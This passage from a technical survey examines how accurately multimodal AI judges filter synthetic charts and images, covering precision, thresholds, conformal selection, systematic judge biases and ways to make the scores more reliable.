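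The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate a filter's errors from its results. *ChartNet* (2026) describes a set of synthetic charts that Pixtral Large, an open-weight multimodal model from Mistral, checked for visual errors. The model flagged 36.5% of the charts. People labelled a random sample of 3,157 and found problems that affected readability in 14.9% before filtering and 5.9% after. These rates imply that for every 1,000 charts, the filter kept about 598 good ones and 37 bad ones, and dropped about 112 bad ones and 253 good ones. It removed three quarters of the bad charts, but more than two thirds of the charts it dropped were readable.

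That estimate is rough, because the 36.5% is an average over the whole run and some of the 253 may have had visual errors that didn't affect readability. Losing them may also have been acceptable for a team that could generate more charts, but the same loss would be harder to accept for a team with a limited supply of published figures.

### Measured precision and recall

Few papers report enough to calculate both pass rates. The pass rate for good images is also called recall.

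*日本語 VLM構築に向けた合成データのフィルタリングの検討* (Oshima, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP with nine small multimodal judges as filters for synthetic Japanese training data. A model wrote 2,453 question-answer pairs about photographs. Each judge saw the photograph, question and answer, and gave a single yes or no covering all 12 criteria. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, accepting 936 pairs and rejecting 1,513. One of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on about 90%.

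The best judge, InternVL2.5-8B, had a recall of 0.938 and a precision of 0.572. It kept nearly everything good, but 43% of what it kept was bad. CLIP did worse on both measures, with a recall of 0.826 and a precision of 0.478, even at its best threshold. CLIP scores similarity to the whole text, so it gave a high score to an answer that described a train, a railway and Mount Fuji correctly but also included a nonsense phrase about rainbow-coloured iron.

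CLIP was 62 times as fast as InternVL, and pairs with very low similarity were nearly all bad. In a simulation, Oshima and colleagues used CLIP to remove the lowest-scoring 27% of pairs and sent the rest to InternVL. The combined filter was as accurate as InternVL alone and 1.36 times as fast.

The audit in *VisionFoundry* (2026) had a much better result. The filter kept 100 of 140 generated images, and people found 99 of those correct. Of the 40 it rejected, 30 were wrong and 10 were correct. The filter therefore passed one of the 31 wrong images, or about 3%, but with so few wrong images, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 17%.

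| Filter | What it judged | Reference labels | Good before | Precision | Good kept | Bad kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (Oshima and colleagues) | Question and answer about a photo | GPT-4o | 38% | 48% | 83% | 56% |
| InternVL2.5-8B (Oshima and colleagues) | Question and answer about a photo | GPT-4o | 38% | 57% | 94% | 43% |
| Pixtral Large (*ChartNet*) | Synthetic chart | People, 3,157 charts | 85% | 94% | About 70% | About 25% |
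| Filter in *VisionFoundry* | Generated image | People, 140 images | 78% | 99% | 91% | 3% |

The two filters with the highest precision also started with the cleanest pools. Pixtral Large multiplied the odds of a good image by 2.8 and InternVL by 2.2, so the gap between 94% and 57% precision comes mostly from the pools. The *VisionFoundry* filter, however, multiplied the odds by about 28.

A filter's overall precision can also hide large differences between the groups of images it keeps. *DiagramBank* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected diagrams from machine-learning papers and had to exclude plots, photographs and tables. CLIP proposed 94,176 candidates, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini voted on each one, and GPT-5.4 settled certain disagreements with CLIP. This kept 57,100 figures. One annotator checked 500 of these without seeing the votes, and the estimated precision was 93.7%.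 It was 95% where CLIP and both voters agreed on a diagram, but 73% where both voters had voted against and GPT-5.4 overruled them. Dropping that last group would remove only 1,865 figures.

The audit covered only the figures that had passed, so it doesn't measure recall. Also, the criterion was the type of figure, which is easier to see than whether a figure is readable.

### When almost everything passes

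In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated diagrams such as food webs, circuits and route maps to train models to extract the connections between their parts. GPT-4o screened each diagram with yes-or-no checks for legible text, visible connectors, clear arrows and excessive overlap. It rejected 23 of 19,223 diagrams, a pass rate of 99.9%. By contrast, Huang and colleagues removed more than half of their candidates with size rules and a two-model screen.

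The *Knossos* diagrams probably were clean. A program drew them all, and before the full run, people had inspected batches of each type and fixed the drawing rules. GPT-4o also had instructions to accept dense layouts and crossing lines as long as the diagram was still readable.

But a judge that can't detect the faults would also pass nearly everything. Suppose all 23 rejections were correct. The pass rate would be the same whether GPT-4o catches 90% of bad diagrams or 1%. At 90%, the pool had about 26 bad diagrams and 3 remain in the dataset. At 1%, the pool had 2,300 and 12% of the dataset is bad.

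Some models do miss the flaws they are meant to catch. In the Japanese study, LLaVA-OneVision-7B passed about 95% of a pool in which 62% of the items were bad. For charts, *ChartM³* (2025) found that models with up to 72 billion parameters often missed hidden data and poor layouts.

One way to find out is to run the screen on diagrams known to be bad. Guo and colleagues report no such test in their account of quality control, but it would be easy to run. A script could take 100 good diagrams and shrink the labels, cover some arrowheads or push boxes on top of each other. If GPT-4o rejected 90 or more, the 23 rejections would be reassuring. Deliberate damage may be easier to spot than natural faults, so it also helps to have people check a random sample of the diagrams that passed. If they find no bad ones among 300, the share of bad diagrams among all that passed is very likely below 1%.

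Numerical scores can bunch at the top in the same way. In *VisCodeBench* (Nguyen, Elton and colleagues, 2026), a model rated the readability of charts drawn by six AI systems, without seeing a reference. Every system averaged above 4.5 out of 5 on every part of the benchmark, including a small model that often failed to produce a chart. If the scores are whole numbers, an average of 4.5 means that a threshold of 4 can reject at most a quarter of the charts. A direct measurement showed that all six systems packed text too tightly on average. That measure penalises charts with more text, so it may be too harsh, but the two results are hard to reconcile if the judge's ratings took spacing into account.

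### Fixed thresholds and top-percentage cuts

Kumar and colleagues' error tables can be used to calculate how much the effect of a fixed threshold depends on the judge. An answer counts as good here if the human rater gave it a 4 or 5, and 54% of answers met that standard.

| Judge | Threshold | Pass rate | Precision | Good kept | Bad kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 4 | 70% | 64% | 82% | 56% |
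| Phi-4 | 4 | 63% | 64% | 74% | 49% |
| Gemini | 4 | 54% | 70% | 70% | 35% |
| LLaVA-Critic | 5 | 33% | 71% | 43% | 21% |
| Phi-4 | 5 | 14% | 68% | 17% | 9% |
| Gemini | 5 | 41% | 75% | 57% | 22% |

With the same items, the same prompt and a threshold of 5, the pass rate ranges from 14% with Phi-4 to 41% with Gemini, so switching from Phi-4 to Gemini would nearly triple the size of the filtered dataset. Even at the strictest threshold, no judge exceeds 75% precision, because all three gave top marks to some very poor answers. Phi-4 gave top marks to 13% of the answers that people rated 1 and only 12% of those they rated 4.

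A top-percentage cut, like the cut at the mean described earlier, adjusts for a harsh or lenient judge. It also adjusts for a judge that squeezes all its scores between 3 and 4, as long as the order stays the same, so score compression is a reason to use relative cuts. The main obstacle is ties. To keep the top 30% with Phi-4, a team would have to randomly choose about a third of the answers that scored 4.

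A relative cut ignores the overall quality of the pool, so it can also be too loose or too strict. If 30% of the images are good and the team keeps the top half, precision can't exceed 60% even with a perfect judge. If 90% are good, the same cut discards good images amounting to at least 40% of the pool. A fixed threshold can keep fewer images from the first pool and more from the second, provided that someone has checked what level of quality it corresponds to for the current judge.

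The two kinds of cut also treat mixed pools differently. *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* (2026) describes a set of digitally altered photographs that a Qwen3 model scored for realism. Only those scoring at least 9 went on to human reviewers. The reported pass rates were about 90% for several types of edit, 70% for replacing an object with a different kind of object, and 55% for removing an object. A pool that starts with equal numbers of a 90% type and a 55% type ends up with about 62% of the first and 38% of the second.

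This may be right, since removals may really look worse. But the judge may also score removals too low, and the same could happen to scatter plots or dense multi-panel figures in a chart dataset. Taking the top share within each type preserves the mix but keeps some weaker images of the difficult types. Human ratings for a few dozen images of each type would show which problem is worse.

### Choosing a threshold for a target precision

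A filter that keeps an image if its whole conformal interval is above the threshold can still let bad images through. The intervals' coverage guarantee is an average over all images, so the misses can be concentrated among the low-quality ones. For LLaVA-Critic, the intervals contained the human rating 90% of the time overall, but only 53% of the time for answers that people rated 1.

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) gives an example from drug discovery, using a dataset in which only 3% of the molecules were active against HIV. Jin and Candès built prediction sets with 90% coverage and selected the molecules whose set contained only "active". About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. At 99% coverage, the share was still above 35%. When a filter selects a small part of the pool, most of what it selects can be wrong even if its overall error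 rate is low.

Their own method controls the expected share of false keeps among the selected items. For an image filter, its simplest form comes down to this. People accept or reject a random sample of $n$ images, and the judge scores both the sample and the $m$ images that remain in the pool. For any threshold $t$, a cautious estimate of the share of false keeps is

$$\frac{m}{n+1} \times \frac{1 + \text{number of rejected sample images scoring at least } t}{\text{number of pool images scoring at least } t}.$$

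The team picks the lowest threshold at which this estimate is within its target. Suppose it has 499 labelled images and a pool of 100,000. If 9 of the images that people rejected score 8 or more, the estimate is 10/500 of the pool, or 2,000 false keeps. If 40,000 images in the pool score 8 or more, about 5% of them are false keeps, and a team with a 5% target can use a threshold of 8.

Several recent methods apply similar ideas to model judges. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) accepts a judge's verdict on a text answer only when the judge's uncertainty is below a limit. It uses labelled data to set that limit so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a target. *SCOPE* (2026) does the same when the judge picks the better of two answers. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) uses calibration data to set the threshold for keeping synthetic training examples.

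All of these guarantees require a labelled sample from the same pool as the images the team will filter, so the team can't use ratings of conference figures to set a threshold for web charts. The labels also have to be right. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) points out that errors in the calibration labels undermine the assumption behind the method. If a hurried reviewer accepts one bad image in five, the filter will control the share of images that this reviewer would reject, and the real share of bad images will be higher. A few hundred images with two or three careful raters each are probably more useful than a thousand with one.

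No threshold can make up for a judge that doesn't separate good from bad. With Gemini's whole-number scores in the table above, no threshold reaches 90% precision, so if a team required that level, the method would correctly keep nothing.

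## Which mistakes do multimodal judges make repeatedly?

Some of a judge's errors change from run to run, while others come back every time. If a chart gets a 7 in one run and an 8 in the next, the difference is random error. If the judge can't see that tick labels are missing, it will overrate the chart in every run, which is systematic error. In symbols, the score for image $i$ in run $r$ is

$$s_{ir} = q_i + b_i + e_{ir},$$

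where $q_i$ is the score that careful human reviewers would give, $b_i$ is the error that the judge repeats on this image, and $e_{ir}$ is the random error. Averaging over many runs shrinks the random part towards zero but leaves $b_i$ unchanged.

### Consistent scores can still be wrong

*Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026) tests how well models can redraw images, including charts, geometry diagrams, circuits and scanned documents, by writing code. A judge compares each redrawn image with the original and scores it from 0 to 5 on four criteria, and a script combines the scores into a weighted total. Two open-weight judges each scored the same 539 pairs of images three times. Four people also rated 180 pairs.

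| | Qwen3.5-122B | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two reruns | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| Average difference between reruns | 0.09 points | 0.16 points |
| Scores within half a point of each other | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| Correlation with the average human rating | 0.836 | 0.849 |

Each judge's scores agreed much better across repeated runs than they did with human ratings. Noise in the human ratings explains only some of this difference, because the average of four raters had a reliability of 0.924. If random error were the only problem, the judges' correlation with people could reach about 0.95. Most of the remaining gap must come from disagreements with people that recur across runs. Averaging any number of runs would raise Kimi's correlation only from 0.849 to about 0.86.

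A team that runs its filter twice and gets nearly the same images has therefore shown only that the random error is small.

### Which faults judges see in charts

In *ChartJudgeBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted faults in good charts to find out what judges overlook. They had Gemini-3-Pro edit the code for 809 charts to damage one property at a time, for example by slightly lowering the maximum of the vertical axis so that the highest values disappeared. This produced 5,180 pairs, each with a good chart and a damaged one. Five experts removed pairs that were ambiguous or had several faults, which left 1,003.

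The judge receives both charts, with no indication of which is the original, and picks the better one. It then repeats the comparison with the order swapped, and the answer counts only if it is right both times. A judge that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always chose the first chart would score 0%.

| Planted fault | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | Seed1.6-VL | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average of all 26 judges |
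|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor colours, such as near-identical shades | 98% | 90% | 93% | 92% | 67% | 49% |
| Lines or markers too thick or too thin | 99% | 80% | 56% | 68% | 41% | 31% |
| Squashed or stretched chart | 89% | 67% | 70% | 50% | 59% | 29% |
| Axis that cuts off the highest values | 93% | 79% | 58% | 45% | 52% | 28% |
| Data series in the legend but not the plot | 99% | 83% | 65% | 51% | 59% | 39% |
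| Legend, title or panel in a bad position | 91% | 83% | 77% | 77% | 40% | 36% |
| Overlapping text | 96% | 77% | 64% | 69% | 57% | 36% |
| All faults | 95% | 80% | 69% | 65% | 54% | 35% |

Most judges detected bad colours more often than missing data. Seed1.6-VL, a model from ByteDance, caught 92% of the colour faults but only 45% of the axes that cut off values. A filter with this weakness would remove ugly charts and keep clean-looking ones that hide some data, which are probably worse for training or testing a model.

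Gemini-3-Pro did by far the best, but it also created the faults, so they may have been unusually easy for it to recognise. Claude's score may be too low, because the script couldn't find a verdict in about 10% of its replies in this task. Accuracy also varied by chart type. Gemini was right on 97% of bar charts and 79% of 3D charts, while Qwen3-VL-32B was right on 79% of bar charts and 32% of 3D charts.

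The planted faults resemble real ones. Wu and colleagues examined 200 charts that four leading models had drawn from code and found visible errors in 159. All but four of those 159 had at least one of the seven faults. Over three quarters had two or more kinds of error, so the judge usually has more than one chance to detect a problem in a bad chart.

Some of these faults may matter little to ordinary readers, though. Ten computer science students compared the same kinds of chart pairs and matched the experts' preference on only 65% of those with bad line or marker sizes. The students could also call both charts good or both bad, which made a match harder. The paper attributes the gap to fatigue and leniency, but a team building a dataset for general readers might reasonably care less about small flaws in line size.

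The order of the charts had a large effect on weaker judges. DeepSeek-VL chose the first chart 99.9% of the time, and even for GPT-5.2, a preference for one position explained 35% of the errors in a sample. This bias can't arise when a filter shows the judge one image at a time, but a judge that can't tell the damaged chart from the good one will probably still give both the same score.

### Accepting charts that should fail

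A judge used as a filter must reject bad images, so recognising the better of two is not enough. The other part of *ChartJudgeBench* is closer to filtering. Models either copied a chart or edited one according to an instruction, and the five experts marked each of the 650 results as acceptable or not. The judge saw the original alongside the result and had to accept or reject the result.

| Judge | Good copies accepted | Bad copies accepted | Good edits accepted | Bad edits accepted |
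|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 94% | 42% | 95% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 16% | 91% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62% | 19% | 84% | 45% |
| Seed1.6-VL | 57% | 16% | 66% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 44% | 88% | 64% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 98% | 91% | 77% | 67% |

Gemini almost always picked the better of two charts, yet it accepted 42% of the bad copies. GPT-5.2 accepted far fewer but also rejected about a third of the good copies. A judge's skill at comparing charts is therefore a poor predictor of its strictness. Gemini's leniency is consistent with the error tables in the previous section, where all the judges overrated the worst answers.

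Judges seem to accept some bad edits because their standards are too lenient, rather than because they miss the flaws. When the prompt included four worked examples, Gemini's acceptance of bad edits fell from 36% to 16%, and GPT-5.2's from 30% to about 18%. LLaVA-Critic-R1 didn't improve. Its extra training as a judge had made it more lenient, raising the share of all edits it accepted from 49% to 72%. The paper doesn't report how the examples affected acceptance of good edits, so some of the improvement may have come from rejecting more edits overall.

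Repeated judging helped less. Wu and colleagues took a majority vote over up to nine runs, which helped some proprietary judges but did little for most open-weight ones and made some slightly worse. We'd expect this from systematic error, because if a judge wrongly accepts a chart in 70% of runs, a majority of nine independent runs will accept it about 90% of the time.

The judges' explanations were also unreliable. In one case, the instruction was to move the legend to the top left corner. Gemini accepted the result because the legend had moved, although it now covered a bar. GPT-5.2 accepted a copy with the wrong data in one panel and wrote that the values closely matched the original. A reviewer still has to check a reason such as "no overlapping text" against the image.

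### Single errors in otherwise good copies

Judges did better when one clear error was the only real difference from a reference. Periasami and colleagues took 71 redrawn images that both judges had scored at least 4.5 out of 5 and changed the code to add one error to each, targeting a particular criterion. Qwen lowered the score for that criterion in 65 cases, by an average of 2.36 points, and Kimi lowered it in 68, by an average of 2.02. Neither judge raised the total score for any damaged image.

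Geometry was the weakest area. The misses included a shortened side of a trapezoid, a broken connection in a parallelogram and a missing right-angle label. Qwen also missed an absent bar in a chart, a changed chemical bond and a gap in a circuit, while Kimi missed a wrong number on a graph's edge. Several of these small details change what the diagram means.

This result is probably too optimistic for a filter without references. A judge can find a missing bar by comparing two charts, but a chart with four bars instead of five may look complete on its own. An axis label printed over its tick labels is visible with or without a reference. The detection rates are therefore more relevant to legibility faults than to content faults.

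A judge may detect an error without lowering the total score enough to reject the image. If a criterion has a weight of 0.3, a drop of 2.36 points lowers the total by only about 0.7, so an image that started at 4.8 would still score 4.1. The *Vision2Code* rubric caps the total when an important criterion scores very low, which serves the same purpose as the floors described earlier.

### Preferences for a style of writing

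Judges can also disagree because they value different things. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) showed judges photos from an online forum, each with the photographer's post and two critiques, one by a person and one by a model. The judges chose the more useful critique. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model's critique, based on 100 posts per model.

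| Critiques by | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73% | 39% | 11% | 11% |
| InternVL3-8B | 81% | 38% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95% | 78% | 73% | 52% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 91% | 84% | 79% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96% | 95% | 94% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 99% | 97% | 85% |

All four judges preferred the strongest models' critiques to the human ones, but they disagreed about the two weakest models. GPT-4o chose InternVL3-8B's critiques over the human ones more often than not, while Claude chose the human ones far more often. No human raters judged which critiques were more useful, so the study can't show which judge was right.

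The judges apparently understood the critiques in much the same way. When asked to rate how similar the two critiques in a pair were in substance, from 1 to 5, any two judges came within one point of each other on 98% of pairs. They differed over which critique was better. This is a reason to be wary of broad criteria such as "high quality" in an image filter, because they leave the judge to decide what counts.

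Length also affected which critiques the judges chose. The models' critiques were usually over 100 words, while the human ones averaged 54. When the models had to write 30 to 60 words instead of 50 to 150, every judge chose their critiques less often, by 7 to 18 percentage points averaged over the six models. Gemini chose those of the two weakest models slightly more often, though, with rates rising from 11–12% to 15–16%. The judges may have been partly right to prefer longer critiques, which have room for more advice.

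A preference for long text has no direct equivalent when the judge sees only an image, but it could still matter if the judge also reads a caption. A judge might have a similar preference for polished or elaborate charts, but this experiment can't show whether that happens.

### Do judges favour their own work?

A judge may give high marks to its own output because it is biased or because the output is good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of text judges, separates these two causes by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted ratings of the same answers.

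Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, instead compared judges with one another. Twelve multimodal models each captioned 4,500 photographs, then scored all the captions one at a time. Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $j$ gave to captions by model $i$. The method adjusts these averages in two steps:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad \tilde{\Phi}_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - m_i}{s_i}.$$

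Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of judge $j$'s averages for the twelve models, so the first step removes differences in the judges' harshness. The second step uses the mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ of the twelve judges' adjusted scores for model $i$. This removes differences in caption quality, because all twelve judges scored the same captions. If $\tilde{\Phi}_{ii}$ is positive, model $i$ rated its own captions higher than the average judge did.

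All twelve models had positive values, with or without human-written captions for reference. The largest was 3.02, for InternVL2.5-8B, and the maximum possible with twelve judges is about 3.3. However, the method divides by the spread among judges, so a large value can come from a tiny difference if the other judges nearly agree. The value doesn't show how many points a model adds to its own captions, or how often that would push a caption over a threshold.

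The judges showed this bias even though they scored each caption separately rather than side by side. But the proposed explanation is that models give higher scores to text they would have been likely to generate, which doesn't obviously apply to a figure drawn by a person. The risk is higher when a judge is given code from its own model family. Lin and colleagues, for example, used the same Qwen model to repair some of the code for their diagrams and later to judge the diagrams together with the code.

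Two studies of images found little sign of the bias. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026), one model described a picture and corrected an image generator's attempts to recreate it. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B each served as the describer. Both models, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which only judged, scored the final images from 0 to 10 for similarity to the target. All three judges, including Qwen, gave higher scores to the images that GPT-5.2 had guided.

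The paper doesn't report a measure of self-preference, but its scores allow a rough check. With Gemini's image generator, GPT-5.2's images led Qwen's by 1.07 points when GPT-5.2 was the judge, 0.89 when Qwen was, and 0.74 when Claude was. GPT-5.2 gave itself the largest lead, but Qwen also gave GPT-5.2 a larger lead than Claude did, which is the opposite of self-preference. With 140 images per pair of models, these differences are weak evidence for or against self-preference. A separate image generator also made every image, so the judges weren't scoring their own output in the usual sense.

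The other evidence comes from Periasami and colleagues, who had a Kimi judge score images that two versions of Kimi-K2.5 drew with code. The Kimi judge scored those versions 0.15 and 0.23 points lower than a Qwen judge did, and both judges ranked all nine systems in the same order.

### Wording, scale and resolution

Changing the prompt can change a judge's scores on the same images. In *Vision2Code*, replacing a general rubric with one for each type of image raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.785 to 0.836 for Qwen and from 0.807 to 0.849 for Kimi. The specific rubrics included important details to check, such as the direction of current in a circuit. They also limited the total score after severe errors, but more than half of the gain remained without those limits. Giving all the criteria equal weight made almost no difference.

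The effect can be much larger for a single fault. In the study by Rückert and colleagues, changing how the model had to answer made it find more than four times as many missing axis labels. A prompt that performs well overall can therefore still be bad at finding the fault a team cares about most.

Changing the range of the scale also makes an old threshold unreliable. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 corresponds to 7.75 on a scale from 1 to 10. If the judge has to use whole numbers, it could give the same image a 7 or an 8, so a threshold of 8 could either reject or keep it. The judge may also use the new scale differently, such as by giving most images an 8. It's safer to score the calibration set again than to convert the threshold.

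Low image resolution can cause errors that no prompt will fix. Suppose a figure is 3,000 pixels wide and its tick labels are 18 pixels high. If the software shrinks the figure to 1,000 pixels wide before passing it to the judge, the labels will be 6 pixels high. The judge might call them illegible although they are clear in the original, or it might guess the text and miss a real mistake. Either error could recur in every run. A team can check for this by scoring some figures at both sizes or by giving the judge enlarged crops of the labels.

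The order of the criteria may affect the scores because a model generates each score from text that includes its earlier ones. If it first gives aesthetics a 9, for example, that 9 may influence its readability score. Rescoring a few hundred images with the order reversed and everything else fixed would show whether the scores shift.

### Does one good score lift the others?

If a judge gives a chart a high readability score because the chart is attractive, it is no longer scoring readability and attractiveness separately. Requiring a minimum readability score would then partly filter for attractiveness a second time. People make this error too, and psychologists call it the halo effect.

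In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked people and models to compare pairs of generated images on six criteria and overall. GPT-4o's ratings on the separate criteria were only weakly related to one another, much less than people's ratings were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings for aesthetics were strongly related to its ratings for correct anatomy, and its ratings for composition were strongly related to its ratings for including the right objects.

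The weak correlations between GPT-4o's ratings on different criteria don't rule out a halo effect, because noise could also produce them. Its ratings on the six criteria correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 to 0.50, so they may contain random errors that make the criteria look less related than they are. Strong correlations between criteria don't prove a halo effect either, since a picture with a distorted hand may really be less attractive. Both models are also fairly old, and comparing pairs of images may produce different correlations from scoring them one at a time.

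Planted errors give a cleaner test because only one property changes. In the 71 cases from Periasami and colleagues, Kimi lowered the total score every time but the targeted score only 68 times, so in at least three cases it must have lowered another criterion's score. That could be spillover, or the judge might have detected the error and counted it under a different criterion, since a missing label could affect both accuracy and completeness.

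The evidence that text can affect visual scores is stronger. GPT-5.6-Sol's clarity scores for the conference figures were much less accurate in the setup that let it revise them after reading the text, though reading the text may not have been the only cause. A team can test its own judge by scoring the same figures with their real captions, with captions from other figures, and with no captions. If the clarity scores change, the judge is using the captions to rate something that should depend only on the image.

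## How can the scores be made more reliable?

Most of a judge's errors recur from run to run, so repeating the same call makes the scores only a little more reliable. A team has to change the instructions, the judge or the threshold instead. Training a judge on human ratings (as with VisJudge) or splitting the rating into several calls (as with SFQ-Agent) can also help, but many teams will want to try simpler changes first.

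### More specific rubrics

Periasami and colleagues wrote rubrics for scoring redrawn images, with a separate set of four criteria for each of 15 image sources. For one set of charts, numerical information and structure count for 30% each, text and legibility for 25%, and cleanliness for 15%. For circuits, the most important criterion is whether the components connect correctly. They compared these rubrics with a general one that applies the same four equally weighted criteria to every image.

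The table compares the judges' scores with the average of the four human ratings for each of the study's 180 redrawn images.

| Rubric | Qwen, Pearson | Qwen, rank | Kimi, Pearson | Kimi, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.807 | 0.820 |
| Specific, without caps | 0.817 | 0.794 | 0.832 | 0.836 |
| Specific, with equal weights | 0.835 | 0.823 | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| Specific, complete | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.861 |

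In the chart rubric, a score of 1.5 or less for numerical information caps the total at 2.5. Without the cap, a chart with 1.5 for numerical information and 5 for everything else would get 3.95 and pass a threshold of 3.5, even though its data is badly wrong.

Removing the caps lowered every correlation more than equalising the weights did. Without caps, Qwen ranked the images slightly worse than it did with the general rubric. A team with limited time should therefore decide which faults are unacceptable before it adjusts the weights. With only 180 images, though, differences of one or two hundredths could easily be due to chance.

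These judges could compare each redrawn chart with the original. A filter for collected figures usually has no original, so it could cap a chart's score for illegible axis labels but not for wrong numbers. The study doesn't show how much of the gain would remain without the originals.

Another option is to fit the rubric to the judge. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) does this for video by starting with the terms each judge uses for errors, then refining the criteria according to what that judge can score reliably. This improved agreement with people for all 16 judges tested, by an average of 32% over a fixed rubric. The method requires some videos with human ratings and notes on their problems, and a team that switches judges may have to repeat the process.

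### Yes-or-no questions

A team can ask several questions with definite answers instead of asking for a readability score out of 10. SciFig-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built to evaluate diagrams of methods, has 20 such questions, five each on technical accuracy, visual clarity, structural consistency and readability. The readability questions include whether the labels are legible at publication size and whether a reader can understand the figure without constantly consulting the paper.

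Claude Opus 4.6 answers the questions using the figure and the paper's method section. The score for each aspect is the share of "yes" answers, so four out of five gives 8 out of 10. Huang and colleagues prefer this to numerical ratings because those depend heavily on the model, the scale and the wording. The answers also show a reviewer what the judge marked as wrong.

The paper reports validation against 60 experts, with correlations of 0.92 for structural consistency and 0.83 for technical accuracy. It gives none for visual clarity or readability. The experts ranged from undergraduates to one postdoctoral researcher, with a median of two years' research experience. They saw two figures for the same paper and chose the better one overall, considering all four aspects. They didn't answer the 20 questions or rate each aspect separately.

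The correlations also seem to compare averages for whole systems rather than scores for individual figures. The paper reports a p-value below 0.01 for the correlation of 0.83, as we'd expect with about nine systems. A correlation that high across hundreds of figures would have a far smaller p-value.

The published tables allow a rough check of the missing aspects. In the papers' own figures for seven systems, the average scores for all four aspects correlate with people's overall preferences at 0.92 to 0.95. These values differ slightly from the reported ones, perhaps because the published ranking omits one system. They suggest that the questions can separate good systems from bad ones, but not that the readability questions measure readability in particular, since the other aspects correlate about as strongly.

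For a filter, the scores of the papers' own figures are more worrying. Human reviewers had accepted all 435 of them, partly for their readability, yet they averaged only 6.8 out of 10 on the readability questions. A filter that required a "yes" to all five questions would therefore reject at least 32% of them. Some wrong rejections are unavoidable under such a rule. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a flawless figure gets five "yes" answers only 59% of the time, but at least four 92% of the time. It therefore makes sense to require a "yes" only for essential questions and allow one or two "no" answers on the others.

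Huang and colleagues didn't compare their questions with a numerical scale on the same figures, so it's unclear how much the format itself helps. Breaking a judgment into small parts doesn't guarantee agreement with people. The judge in *Modality Maturity Index* applied a rubric one criterion at a time but agreed with people on only 66.5% of images.

### Averaging over score probabilities

Before a model prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. A team with access to these probabilities can use their average instead of the printed number:

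$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, P(k).$$

If the judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 3 and 40% to a score of 4, the weighted average is 3.4. This could separate charts that would otherwise tie at 3, which is useful when a team keeps a fixed share of its pool.

The benefit of using a probability-weighted average score depends on how confident the judge is. Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of the probability on one score for 83% of items. For those items, the average can differ from the printed score by at most 0.04. Phi-4 was this confident on 43% of items and LLaVA-Critic on 26%, so averaging would change more of their scores.

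Tiny differences in probability can still contain useful information. Gemini had the narrowest conformal intervals of the three judges despite its extreme confidence, because the intervals used the relative sizes of all five probabilities. Averaging may therefore be a reasonable way to break ties, but it can't correct a judge that is confidently wrong. Some commercial models also don't provide the probabilities.

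### Worked examples in the prompt

A team can also show the judge some rated images before the one it has to score. This is no longer zero-shot, but it still requires no training. The most encouraging evidence for charts comes from Wu and colleagues, who showed Gemini-3-Pro four examples and more than halved the share of bad edits it accepted.

Adding scored examples to the prompt doesn't always make a judge stricter. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked six multimodal models to rate generated images of food, clothing and buildings from 1 to 5. The models gave a 1 or 2 in only 6% to 16% of their ratings. On 213 images that American annotators rated 2 or lower on average, at most 24% of any model's ratings were that low. When the researchers added five examples to the prompt, one for each score, the models gave more high scores but still rarely used the low ones.

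These were questions of taste, chosen because American and Chinese annotators were likely to disagree. Each example also consisted of only an image and a rating. It's probably easier to learn from an example that a covered bar makes a chart unacceptable than to learn why a particular meal deserves a 2. A team can check whether examples help by scoring its calibration set with and without them, leaving out the images used as examples. It should look at both the good and the bad images.

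### Comparing images instead of scoring them

Kumar and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison when a judge's scores are too uncertain to use individually. A judge that can't reliably choose between a 3 and a 4 for a chart may still correctly pick it as clearer than another one. The best evidence for charts is Gemini's 95% accuracy on planted faults, though most of the open-weight models that Wu and colleagues tested scored below 50%.

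Their pairs were also easier to compare than those in real filtering, because the two charts in each pair were identical apart from one fault. Figures from different papers may differ in type, data and purpose, so the judge might have to compare a cluttered heat map with a line chart that has small labels.

A comparison also doesn't show whether either image is good enough. A team could compare each candidate with a few reference images that people consider just acceptable, and keep the candidates that usually win. With five reference images and both orders, each candidate would need ten calls, or a million calls for a pool of 100,000. Comparing every pair in that pool in both orders would take about 10 billion calls. None of these studies tests a filter with reference images, so a team should first try it on a small sample.

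### Requiring two judges to agree

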